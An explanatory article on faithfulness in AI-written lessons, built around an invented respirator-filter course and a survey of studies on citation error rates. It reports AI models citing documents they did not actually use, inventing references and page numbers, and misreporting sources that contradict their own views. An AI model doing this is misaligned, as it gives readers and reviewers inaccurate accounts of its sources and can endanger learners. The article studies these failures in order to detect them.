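# Keeping AI-written lessons faithful to their sources

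## What it means for a lesson to be faithful to its sources

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a lesson from dozens of documents. The lesson's *source set* is the fixed collection of documents that its content should come from. The lesson is *faithful* if it contains only what the source set supports. A faithful lesson can still be wrong, for example if it repeats a misprint from a manual. Faithfulness is easier to check than truth, because a reviewer can compare the lesson with the documents, whereas finding out how long a dust filter lasts requires testing it.

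Reviewers check one *claim* at a time. A claim is a single, self-contained factual statement, so "They last 8 hours" becomes a claim only once someone replaces "they" with what it refers to.

### From thirty documents to one lesson

A hypothetical course on breathing protection for people who work in dust has 12 lessons with 1,200 claims, drawn from 30 documents such as manuals and test reports.

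Software first converts the documents to plain text and cuts them into passages. In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), which describes a tutoring system for university courses, each passage is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and shares 100 tokens with its neighbour. The software then turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for a query, such as "how long do type P filters last", and finds the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. It gives those passages to the language model to write from, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

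One search is enough for a short answer, but a long text usually takes more stages. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models write survey articles, includes a workflow in which the model plans an outline from summaries of all the documents. For each section, it reads the full text of the most important documents, takes notes on the section's topic, and drafts from the outline, the notes and the sections already written. A final editing pass makes the terminology consistent.

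Lessons are often rewritten again to suit the learner. Google's LearnLM Team (2025), in *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook*, built a system that rewrites a textbook chapter for a given school grade and swaps some examples for ones about the learner's hobbies. The system then produces slides, an audio lesson, a mind map and quizzes from the rewritten text, so an error in the rewriting can appear in every format.

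Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), who developed *VeriTrail* to trace such errors, count the *generative steps* in a process, meaning the steps in which a model writes new text instead of copying a passage unchanged. Retrieval-augmented generation has one, because the search only copies. The survey workflow has at least five (summaries, outline, notes, draft, edit), and each gives errors another chance to arise and spread. However, a process with a single step has to leave material out if the documents do not fit into the model's input.

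### One sentence about a filter

Manual A in the invented course contains the sentence "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust." Test report B contains the sentence "In humid air, type P filters failed after 5 hours." The draft lesson reads, "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours [B]."

The draft leaves out "in dry dust" and "up to", so it presents a maximum under good conditions as the result to expect in every workplace. It also omits the 5 hours, and the letter in brackets cites report B, which contradicts the sentence. These errors could have entered during note-taking, when the notes were merged, or when the text was shortened for learners, and the finished sentence doesn't show which.

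Strictly, A and B do not contradict each other. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a paper on how models handle disagreeing search results, classes such cases as "complementary information", where the answers concern different things, one person can accept them all, and a good text combines them. The conflict is between report B and the unconditional 8 hours, and a learner who sees only the draft cannot know this. This is a known tendency in model-written summaries. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) notes that many systems smooth over disagreement and overrepresent majority opinions.

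Some checks would miss the problem too. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that common methods pool all the documents and may accept a claim if just one supports it. Its own method compares the claim with each document separately and flags any claim that one document supports and another contradicts. It counts partial support as support, so it would probably classify one of the two sources, manual A and report B, as supporting the filter sentence and the other as contradicting it.

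### Four kinds of error

A *distortion* is a claim that changes the content of a source, such as by dropping a condition or altering a number. An example is "Type P filters last 8 hours [A]." Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, classified the ways summaries broaden a finding. A summary may turn a result about a counted group into a statement about a whole category ("most of the filters lasted" becomes "filters last"), move a past-tense result into the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. Peters and Chin-Yee grant that broad statements are sometimes warranted and make science easier to follow, but someone who asked for a summary did not ask for a broader conclusion. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, found a clear distortion when they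 compared models for a business school's tutor, where one model turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee.

*Misattribution* means crediting a claim to a source that does not support it, though another source may. For example, "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust [B]" is faithful to the source set but cites the wrong document. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a model's answers about their own papers. One answer described a theme common to "all three papers" when there were four, and referred to content that appeared only in the fourth.

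A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a work or page that does not exist, such as "[A, page 212]" for a 90-page manual. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found a citation to page 13 of a ten-page article and another to table 19 of a paper with four tables. Anyone who checks the source will find such errors, but people do not reliably check. Only one of the ten scientists in the study's second phase noticed invented citation details before getting a checklist, and that scientist had spotted mistakes in their own name.

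An *omission* leaves out something in the source set that the learner needs. "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust [A]" is accurate and correctly cited, but without report B it could mislead someone who works in a damp tunnel. In the scientists' study, one answer correctly listed four measurements made on a set of microphones but left out the calibration settings, and the experts thought this made the answer misleading. A lesson can be faithful in the strict sense and still have this fault. Checking claim by claim will not find it, because that only covers the claims in the lesson.

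### True, supported, used

Someone reviewing a claim can ask whether it is true, whether the cited passage supports it, and whether the model used that passage to write it. The answers differ more often than one might expect, and evaluations sometimes combine the questions. Google's LearnLM Team asked education experts whether each part of a lesson was "faithful to the source and accurate", which gives a rater no clear way to answer if the lesson faithfully repeats a mistake in the source.

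In ordinary schools, an answer can be true without being supported by the textbook. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), teachers rejected fluent and defensible answers that departed from the textbook their pupils would be examined on. One teacher generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the book. A working link is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Shapiro and Lindemann warn that a valid link to a textbook passage can accompany a misreading of the passage's conditions.

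The hardest part of faithfulness to establish is whether the model used the passage it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. The model may have the answer from its training and only afterwards pick a document to cite, which they call post-rationalization. The citation is correct if that document names the capital, but wrong if it is about Berlin's nightlife. They reserve the term "citation faithfulness" for cases where the document both supports the statement and causally contributed to it. Readers cannot tell from a citation whether the model used the document or added it later, and the paper's experiments suggest that later addition is common.

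How much this matters to a learner is debatable. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a pipeline for software guides that deliberately adds sources afterwards. If the model picks up a fact from a video, it must find that fact in official documentation and cite the documentation. This benefits the learner, but adding sources afterwards becomes a problem when nobody checks that they support the claim. Perhaps that is how "[B]" got into the filter sentence, since report B also mentions type P filters and a number of hours.

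### Verdicts and scores

An *automatic checker* is a model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson let theirs return three verdicts:

- *Fully supported*: the source text strongly implies the whole claim, so that a careful reader would infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge.
- *Not fully supported*: the text does not strongly imply at least one part of the claim. It may contradict that part, hint at it weakly or not mention it.
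- *Inconclusive*: the text is ambiguous or conflicting, and neither of the other verdicts is clearly better.

The filter sentence is not fully supported, whether the checker compares it with A, with B or with both. A sentence would be inconclusive only if the sources contradicted each other about it. In report B, type P filters fail after 5 hours in humid air. If they lasted 8 hours in the same air in another document, C, then "Type P filters fail after 5 hours in humid air" would be inconclusive against the source set. The verdict "not fully supported" covers both sentences that a test report contradicts and sentences that the documents don't mention, and a reviewer will want to know which it is.

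For a whole lesson, two scores are in common use. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined both for search engines that answer in prose. They counted by sentence, and they wanted a citation for every statement about the outside world, however obvious. Here is their method on five sentences from the invented course:

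| Draft sentence | Content of the cited documents | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Type P filters protect you for 8 hours [B]. | B: failure after 5 hours in humid air | No | 0 of 1 |
| 2. Keep new filters in their sealed bag [A]. | A: the same instruction | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 3. Replace filters that are torn or wet [A, D]. | A: torn filters only; D: wet filters only | Yes, jointly | 2 of 2 |
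| 4. Check the seal of your mask before each shift [A, E]. | A: the same instruction; E: nothing about seals | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 5. Never wash a filter. | No citation | No | None |

Recall is 3 of 5 sentences, or 60%. Precision is 4 of 6 citations, or 67%. Each document cited in sentence 3 supports only half of it, but both citations count because together they support the whole sentence.

The scores need careful reading. Attaching all 30 documents to every sentence would raise recall but sharply lower precision. Sentence 5 lowers recall because it lacks a citation, even if manual A forbids washing filters and the sentence is therefore faithful. Recall also depends on how the text is divided. Splitting sentence 3 into its two claims raises recall to 4 of 6, or 67%, without changing the content. Deleting sentence 1 raises recall to 75% and precision to 80%, but leaves the learner with no information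 about how long a filter lasts.

### Why lessons are harder than reports

A lesson has to be simple, whereas a research report can keep its qualifications, footnotes and dull sentences. Google's LearnLM Team aims its rewriting at a target on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, a readability formula based on sentence and word length. The team also asks for the facts and coverage to stay intact, but under the formula alone, cutting a qualification such as "in dry dust" improves the score.

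Lessons also include material that is not in any source. The Google system, for example, explains markets through football transfers, which a checker would not find in the economics textbook. A reviewer needs to check whether such an example applies the idea correctly. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model invented an example about choosing where to buy a drink that misapplied the method it was meant to teach, and that a reviewer caught the error. Quizzes complicate checking further because their wrong options are deliberately false.

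Finished lessons tend to lose their citations. The software guides of Hernandez and colleagues each have a single list of sources, and a spoken lesson has no obvious place for even that. Recall and precision then have to be measured on an earlier draft that still has its citations.

The biggest difference is in the readers. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students can check whether a reference exists, but detecting subtler errors such as flawed reasoning takes subject expertise. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics to see how learners would handle them. The 177 participants had a textbook, a search engine and a small cash bonus for reporting problems, but a learner had only about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting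 an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who met the errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, against 60 to 66 percent in the group without errors. The study was quasi-experimental and used a chatbot rather than a written lesson, but some participants said they did not check an answer because it did not contradict anything they already knew, and that reason would apply to written lessons too.

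## How often cited AI text misstates its sources

Published error rates for cited AI text run from about 3% to 96%, mostly because researchers count different things. The same text can have different error rates per link, per claim and per answer, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Checking that a source exists is easier than checking the other two.

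### Links and references that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten models gave when answering 100 research questions. If a link did not open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If there was a copy, the link had once worked. Otherwise, it had probably never existed. Depending on the model, 5 to 18% of all links did not open, and 3 to 13% of all links had probably never existed. (The paper's list of models adds up to 23,269 links, though its abstract gives 53,090.) The archive has gaps, so a real page that it never saved would count as invented.

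Two of the ten were *deep research systems*, which use model agents to search many sources and write a long cited report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with an ordinary web search. The difference comes from Google's system, which supplied 11,309 of the pair's 15,430 links and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's system invented 3.5% of its links, less than most of the ordinary search models.

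Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links as they wrote, and the share of links that did not open fell below 1%. A much smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

The rates are far worse when models write without searching. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, had four older models write academic paragraphs with reference lists and looked up all 17,443 references in two scholarly databases. They confirmed at most 47.5% of any model's references under any set of instructions. With the plainest instructions, they confirmed 38% for Claude Sonnet and 24% for GPT-4o. When the instructions asked for works from a recent span of years, those figures fell to 12% and 2%, although nearly all the references gave a year within that span.

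Some of the unconfirmed references are real. Between 36 and 61% only partly matched a database record. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and judged 16 fabricated and 4 real, but could not tell whether the other 15 were real.

Requiring more citations may not make AI text more reliable. For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with four AI systems. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, and looser requirements with more unsupported claims.

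A course with a fixed source set can avoid most of this, because software can check every citation against a list of 30 documents. It is harder to check whether the cited document supports the claim.

### Working links, unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. The paper draws on 130 research questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered 30. Software split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. Three tests then checked whether the link opens, whether the page is on the sentence's topic, and whether the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. An automatic checker ran the last two.

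For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100% of links worked and 81 to 96% of citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77% of citations passed the fact check. The median was 54%, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17 to 40% of questions, and 24 to 51% of their citations passed.

The checker failed sentences that the cited page contradicted, but also those that the page did not contain or left uncertain. The way sentences are paired with citations probably adds failures too. A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model took from elsewhere. Each citation is also judged separately, so "Replace filters that are torn or wet [A, D]" would probably fail twice, even though A and D together support it.

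The results also depend on how much of each source the checker received. A checker that gets only the opening of a manual will treat a fact on page 40 as absent. For the topic test, Onweller and colleagues cut each source to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They don't say whether they did the same for the fact check. If they did, some claims were wrongly marked as failures.

In a further experiment, they limited the number of tool calls, meaning the individual requests that a model sends to its search tools. These are the shares of citations that passed the fact check:

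| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, although at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. A fall is plausible, since both models show one, but its size is uncertain. The paper gives no citation counts for the individual points, and GPT-5.4's first score, 78.6%, could come from as few as 14 citations, 11 of which passed. Most of GPT-5.4's fall also occurs in two steps, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150, with little change in between.

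### What the 30.6% counts

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Verified Misguidance*. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects from medicine to bicycle repair, and put them to ten models with web search from five companies. They downloaded as many of the cited pages as they could, which gave them 761,495 pairs of cited text and source. GPT-4o mini was the automatic checker. The researchers instructed it to read the entire page and capped pages at 50,000 characters, so truncation is a smaller worry here.

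The checker chose among five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of pairs | In the 30.6%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source contains the main claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The source makes the claim with less certainty or a narrower scope | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The source argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The source has related content, but the claim belongs to a different context | 6.1% | Yes |
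| Fabricated | The source does not contain the claim | 24.5% | Yes |

The 30.6% covers claims that a reader could not find in the cited page. Many of these may be misattributed, with support in some other document. The abstract confusingly describes the 30.6% as citations that distort their sources, but a distortion such as dropping "in dry dust" would fall under "amplified", which the 30.6% excludes. Counting everything short of full support gives 38.8%.

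In one example, a model answered a question about probiotics and swimming in dirty water. It cited a probiotics seller's blog for the claim that "daily spore probiotics" strengthen a swimmer's defences. The page was about chlorine and bromine in pools, and a search for six key terms from the cited text found none of them.

Seo and colleagues also scored whether each type of source suits its subject; for example, a personal blog is suitable for cooking but not for medicine. They rated 27.1% of citations as coming from unsuitable types of source, and 38.3% of those in medicine, law and finance.

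Models that did well on support tended to do badly on suitability. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and only 8.0% of its sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations failed on support. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on support in 12.3% of cases and on suitability in 30.1%. Differences in measurement may explain some of this gap. For the OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity models, the checker received the two sentences before each citation marker, one of which may be unrelated to the source. For the Anthropic and Google models, it received text that the company's software had linked to the source. This can't explain the whole gap, because Google's two models failed on support in 30% and 33% of cases, while one of Perplexity's failed in only 18%. A producer who limits the model to a chosen set of sources decides on suitability before the model writes anything, and so largely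 avoids the trade-off.

The paper's abstract puts the share of users who meet at least one bad citation at up to 96%, while its introduction puts it at up to 90%. The results support the 96% figure, but as a share of answers rather than users. The share of answers with at least one failure of support, suitability or purpose (whether that kind of page fits the question) ranges from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, and exceeds 90% for four of the ten models. For failures of support alone, the range is 35.6% to 91.8%.

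### Do more documents mean more errors?

A lesson usually starts from a set of documents, not a web search. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of 2 to 10 news articles or conversations, with each document about 750 words long, and asked them to list what the documents contained on a given subtopic. The researchers already had a list of the correct points, so they could count both wrong points and missing ones.

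Increasing the number of documents from 2 to 10 changed the share of wrong points only slightly, by about 5% for most models and up to 10% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the models left out many more of the correct points.

Errors made up 20 to 45% of points for news and 52 to 75% for conversations, but not all of these errors were unfaithful claims. Any point that matched nothing on the list counted as wrong, even if it was a true statement about another topic or a vague restatement of the subtopic. The researchers examined over 700 points by hand and found that most errors were of these kinds.

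When Belem and colleagues asked about a subtopic that the documents did not discuss, GPT-4o still wrote a summary about 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 79%. Such summaries became more common as the number of documents grew. A course outline with a heading that the sources don't cover risks the same error.

Errors may have stayed flat here but risen steeply in Onweller and colleagues' experiment because ten short articles fit easily into a model's input, while 150 tool calls can return far more text than a model can use well. How much of each document the model receives may matter more than how many documents it gets. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested this with a small model. Showing the model more of each source raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported from 45 to 58%. When the correct sources were supplied in advance, the same change raised the share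 from 37 to 58%, so having the right documents was not enough when the model received too little of each.

Onweller and colleagues also suggest that models which cite more are less accurate. But in Seo and colleagues' data, citations failed to support their claims less often in answers with more than 20 citations (28%) than in answers with one to five (34%). This may reflect which models cite a lot, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 does so and its citations rarely fail. For a course drawn from 30 documents, there is better evidence that adding more documents leads to omissions than that it makes citations less accurate.

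### Newer models and closed collections

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in a setting closer to course production. They generated 222 questions answerable from four clinical guidelines and gave 14 models the same relevant sections for each question. The models had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. An automatic checker then received only the question, the claim and its quotes.

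Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached an exact quote to 98.0% of them. The quotes at least partly supported 97.7% of the claims but fully supported only 37.1%. The fully supported share was 33.1% for Kimi K3, 73.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 78.3% for GPT-5 Mini, the highest of the group.

Opus 5 got fewer than 63% of its claims wrong, because often the section supported the claim but the model had quoted too little of it. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotes, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1% for Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4, leaving about 15% and 7% without a fully supporting quote. These are probably the published rates closest to what a course producer needs, though a few of the remaining claims had no usable quote to begin with and may be faithful.

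In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested a longer task. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Google's NotebookLM all 102 articles behind a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. Each tool wrote a synthesis based on ten questions. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool wrote each one, and found them largely accurate but not very insightful. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give an error rate per claim.

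The tools did worse at judging how much an article said about the topic. All three identified the 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in substance, but they also included 40 to 79% of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing. In a lesson, this kind of error could turn an aside in one manual into a main point. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers not to use an AI-written synthesis as a first draft, but to check each of its claims against the articles.

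A model may misstate a source more often when the source contradicts its training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested documents written in an official style, some of which made claims that conflicted with the model's own position. Claude Sonnet reported 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully, compared with about 99% of those that agreed with its position. When it was told to reason first, it reported only 10.3% of the conflicting documents faithfully, often because it treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. Most manuals will not cause this problem, but a test report that contradicts standard advice might.

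### Audits of medical answers and news

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, used a language model to check whether the web pages cited in medical answers supported those answers. Zhang and colleagues summarise the study as finding that at least half of the answers lacked full support, and Seo and colleagues give the upper end of that range as 90%.

The largest audit with human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs, and professional journalists assessed the answers. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

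Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. In the full EBU and BBC report, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with under 25% for every other assistant. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

The journalists also found high error rates, so these are hard to blame on automatic checkers alone. Their results also suggest some progress. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers had significant issues in an earlier BBC study, compared with 37% in the EBU study. The 37% apparently covers only the BBC's share of the questions.

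### Why the rates differ

Some models appear in several studies, so comparing their results shows how much the method matters. The table gives the share of citations that failed to support their claims in the two web studies, and the share of claims without a fully supporting quote in the guideline study.

| Model | Onweller and colleagues | Seo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
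| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 12% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 13% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 33% | Not shown |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 30% | Not shown |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61% | 45% | 22% |

The web studies rank the models in broadly the same order but report very different failure rates. The guideline study reverses that order. Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly there because it left a quarter of its claims uncited and often failed to copy quotes exactly, while GPT-5 Mini did well on both measures. A model's rank on one task is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another, and anyone choosing a model for a course should test it on the course's own documents.

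The error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per statement or per answer. If 30% of statements lack support and errors are independent, an answer with only two statements has a 51% chance of containing at least one error. SourceCheckup's high rates per answer are therefore compatible with a much lower rate per statement. In Seo and colleagues' data, 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed to support their claims, but 63% of its answers contained such a failure, because an average answer had 12.7 citations. If the failures were independent, about 83% of answers would have contained one, so they probably cluster in certain answers. Lessons in the invented course average 100 claims each, and at almost any of these rates every lesson will contain an error.

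How strictly a checker treats partly supported claims can matter as much. A lesson might state "Type P filters last 8 hours [A]" when manual A gives "up to 8 hours in dry dust". Seo and colleagues' checker would probably label this claim amplified, so it would not count toward the 30.6%. Zhang and colleagues' checker would probably label it partially supported, so it would fail the strict count but pass the lenient one. In the news audit, 45% of answers had a significant issue, and 81% had at least some problem. Belem and colleagues found that how they treated partial matches changed the results by less than 5% for news and by about 30% for conversations.

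The citation errors a model can make depend on its task. A model that searches the web can cite a page that is dead, unsuitable or barely used in its answer. Few of these errors are possible when a model works from four guidelines, but it can still claim more than the guidelines support.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Seo and colleagues compared their checker with three human annotators on 200 examples, and it agreed with the majority 90.5% of the time. Onweller and colleagues adjusted theirs after reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts by hand. A 10% error rate in the checker matters little when half the citations fail, but if only 5% fail, the checker's mistakes could outnumber the real failures.

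Newer models help less than one might expect. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported 51.5% of statements from AI search engines. Three years later, Onweller and colleagues found a median pass rate of 54% of citations, although the methods differ too much for a strict comparison. In Seo and colleagues' data, larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones from the same company. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on source support slightly more often than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

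### What the rates predict for a lesson

For the invented course, the 7 to 15% left over in the guideline study would mean roughly 90 to 180 of the 1,200 claims. Seo and colleagues' 30.6% would mean 367, and the median failure rate in Onweller and colleagues' study would mean about 550. The lowest range is the most sensible starting point for planning because those models worked from a small closed collection, but it may well be too optimistic. The models wrote each answer in a single step, the answers had about three claims each, and every question had an answer in the guidelines, whereas a lesson merges more documents and goes through more rewriting.

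| Rate | What it helps predict | What it does not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues: 3–13% of links probably never existed | Invented links, if the model may add web sources and nobody tests them | Errors in a course that can cite only its own documents |
| Zhao and colleagues: at most 47.5% of references confirmed | The danger of a "further reading" list written without a search | Whether the real references support any claim, or how newer models do |
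| Onweller and colleagues: 39–77% of frontier models' citations pass the fact check | That working links and on-topic pages are poor evidence of support | The share of unsupported claims when the source set is fixed |
| Onweller and colleagues: from 79 to 17% and from 80 to 58% with more tool calls | The direction of the risk when a drafting system searches at length | The size of the effect for 30 documents |
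| Seo and colleagues: 30.6% of citations fail on support | How often a cited web page lacks the claim | Dropped conditions and overstated certainty |
| Seo and colleagues: 27.1% of citations from unsuitable source types | The risk of letting the model choose sources | Errors in a course whose sources an expert has chosen |
| Seo and colleagues: 71–96% of answers have at least one bad citation | That a text with many citations will rarely be free of errors | How many errors it has, or how serious they are |
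| Belem and colleagues: wrong points change little from 2 to 10 documents, but omissions grow | More omissions as the source set grows | Results for long manuals or current models |
| Zhang and colleagues: quotes fully support 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims, or 85.1% with better quotes | How often a reviewer must look beyond the quote, and a rough range for unsupported claims | Errors from merging documents or simplifying them for learners |
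| Al Kalbani and colleagues: tools overrate 40–79% of 84 passing mentions | Minor remarks that become main points | The share of false or unsupported claims |
| *Emergent Unfaithfulness*: 66.7% of conflicting documents reported faithfully | Trouble with sources that contradict a model's training | Errors with uncontroversial sources |
| SourceCheckup: 50–90% of medical answers not fully supported | That health content needs checking claim by claim | The share of wrong claims in a lesson |
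| EBU and BBC: 45% of news answers have a significant issue | That expert human reviewers will also find many faults | Errors in material drawn from a fixed source set, where outdated web pages play no part |

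## What is known about errors in AI-written lessons

Researchers have rarely counted the unsupported claims in AI-written lessons. In most studies, experts rate how good a lesson is, and they tend to be fairly positive. It is hard to tell from these ratings how many sentences are wrong, but the studies do show which kinds of error to expect when a model turns sources into teaching material.

### Physics plans scored by software

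Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, had five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok) each write three plans for a high-school lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum. The three prompts contained the same information in different layouts. No teacher judged the 15 plans. Instead, a program searched each one for expected equations and constants, such as the speed of light, and compared them with reference values. It then calculated a "Hallucination Index":

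index = (2 × major errors) + (1 × minor errors)

A reversed or mistaken concept is a major error. A value more than 10% off or an expected item missing from the plan is a minor error.

Liu found no factual inaccuracies in any plan. The chatbots' average scores, from 2.00 for Grok to 2.83 for DeepSeek, therefore reflect omissions, although the name of the index suggests that it measures invented content. ChatGPT's average of 2.50 over three plans requires a total of 7.5 points, but the formula cannot produce a half point from whole errors. For one prompt layout, the paper's text gives an average of 2.0 and its table gives 2.20, and only 2.20 is consistent with the other averages. With one plan per chatbot and prompt, differences this small could easily be chance.

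Such an index can miss errors like the one in the filter sentence. If "8 hours" were an expected item, "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours" would contain it and score zero. A lesson that didn't mention filter life would score one point, so the lesson with the dangerous sentence would get the better score. The chatbots also had no source documents, so the study tested their knowledge of physics, not their faithfulness to sources.

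### Lessons rated by people

A model given documents may still cite them improperly. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (Lin, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a lesson designer chose research articles on tutoring, and GPT-4o used them to write training for new online maths tutors. The researchers generated 15 lessons by using five methods on each of three topics. The methods ranged from writing the whole lesson at once to writing its five sections separately. Two experienced tutors checked each lesson against 17 criteria, and a third helped settle disagreements.

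All 15 lessons had useful examples and well-structured scenarios, but the tutors accepted the references as authentic in only one. Splitting the work into three steps raised the average score from 10.67 to 14.67 out of 17 but did not fix the references. The best lesson met 16 of the 17 criteria, failing only on the authenticity of its references. Someone who saw only its score would not know that the reference list was unusable.

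*Rethinking the Textbook* (2026) describes AI-OER Studio, a prototype in which GPT-4 writes textbook chapters for a chosen school grade. Twelve education experts who had advised on the tool's design rated two unedited chapters, one on food webs and one on the Industrial Revolution. Six were teachers, three instructional designers and three librarians. On a scale of 1 to 5, the chapters averaged 4.15 for factual accuracy, 4.40 for fit with learning objectives and 3.95 for avoiding bias. One expert noticed that the history chapter credited James Watt with inventing the first steam engine in 1769, although Thomas Newcomen had invented one in 1712. The chapter still scored 4 for accuracy because this was the only factual mistake reported in its 1,500 words.

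EduStax, a tool from the free-textbook publisher OpenStax, builds a lesson from a chosen section of a book. According to OpenStax's *A different AI instructional tool*, teachers in a blind comparison rated its lessons as comparable to those of a subject expert and could not reliably tell which were AI-made. OpenStax does not report how many teachers or lessons were involved, or how many errors were found. Starting from a reviewed textbook should help, but passing for an expert's work is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, "Type P filters last 8 hours" omits a condition but still reads like something an expert might write.

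In *Bots and Beginners* (2025), ten teacher educators rated three AI-written social studies plans above three by trainee teachers, without knowing which were which. The criteria named in its abstract include clarity, activities and critical thinking, but not factual accuracy. For *StudentBench* (2026), Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues had 51 expert tutors make 2,028 comparisons between pairs of AI-written lesson plans. One of the eight questions the tutors answered was about the accuracy of examples and answer keys. But these comparisons only rank the plans, so the better plan of a pair can still contain errors.

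### Why 4 out of 5 is not an error rate

The experts' scale defined 4 as "good" without tying it to a number of errors, so an average of 4.15 out of 5 doesn't show what share of a chapter's claims are correct. A chapter with one known mistake and one with eight unnoticed mistakes could both score 4. The experts' scores were close, but experts who overlook the same error will also give similar scores.

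An average score also doesn't show how serious an error is. Suppose a lesson in the invented course has 99 faithful claims and one wrong one, "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours". By the standard applied to the steam engine chapter, this lesson would also score 4. Naming the wrong inventor in a history chapter endangers nobody, but a learner who trusted the filter claim in a damp tunnel might work for three hours with a failed filter. To decide whether to release a lesson, a reviewer needs a list of the wrong claims and what each could lead a learner to do.

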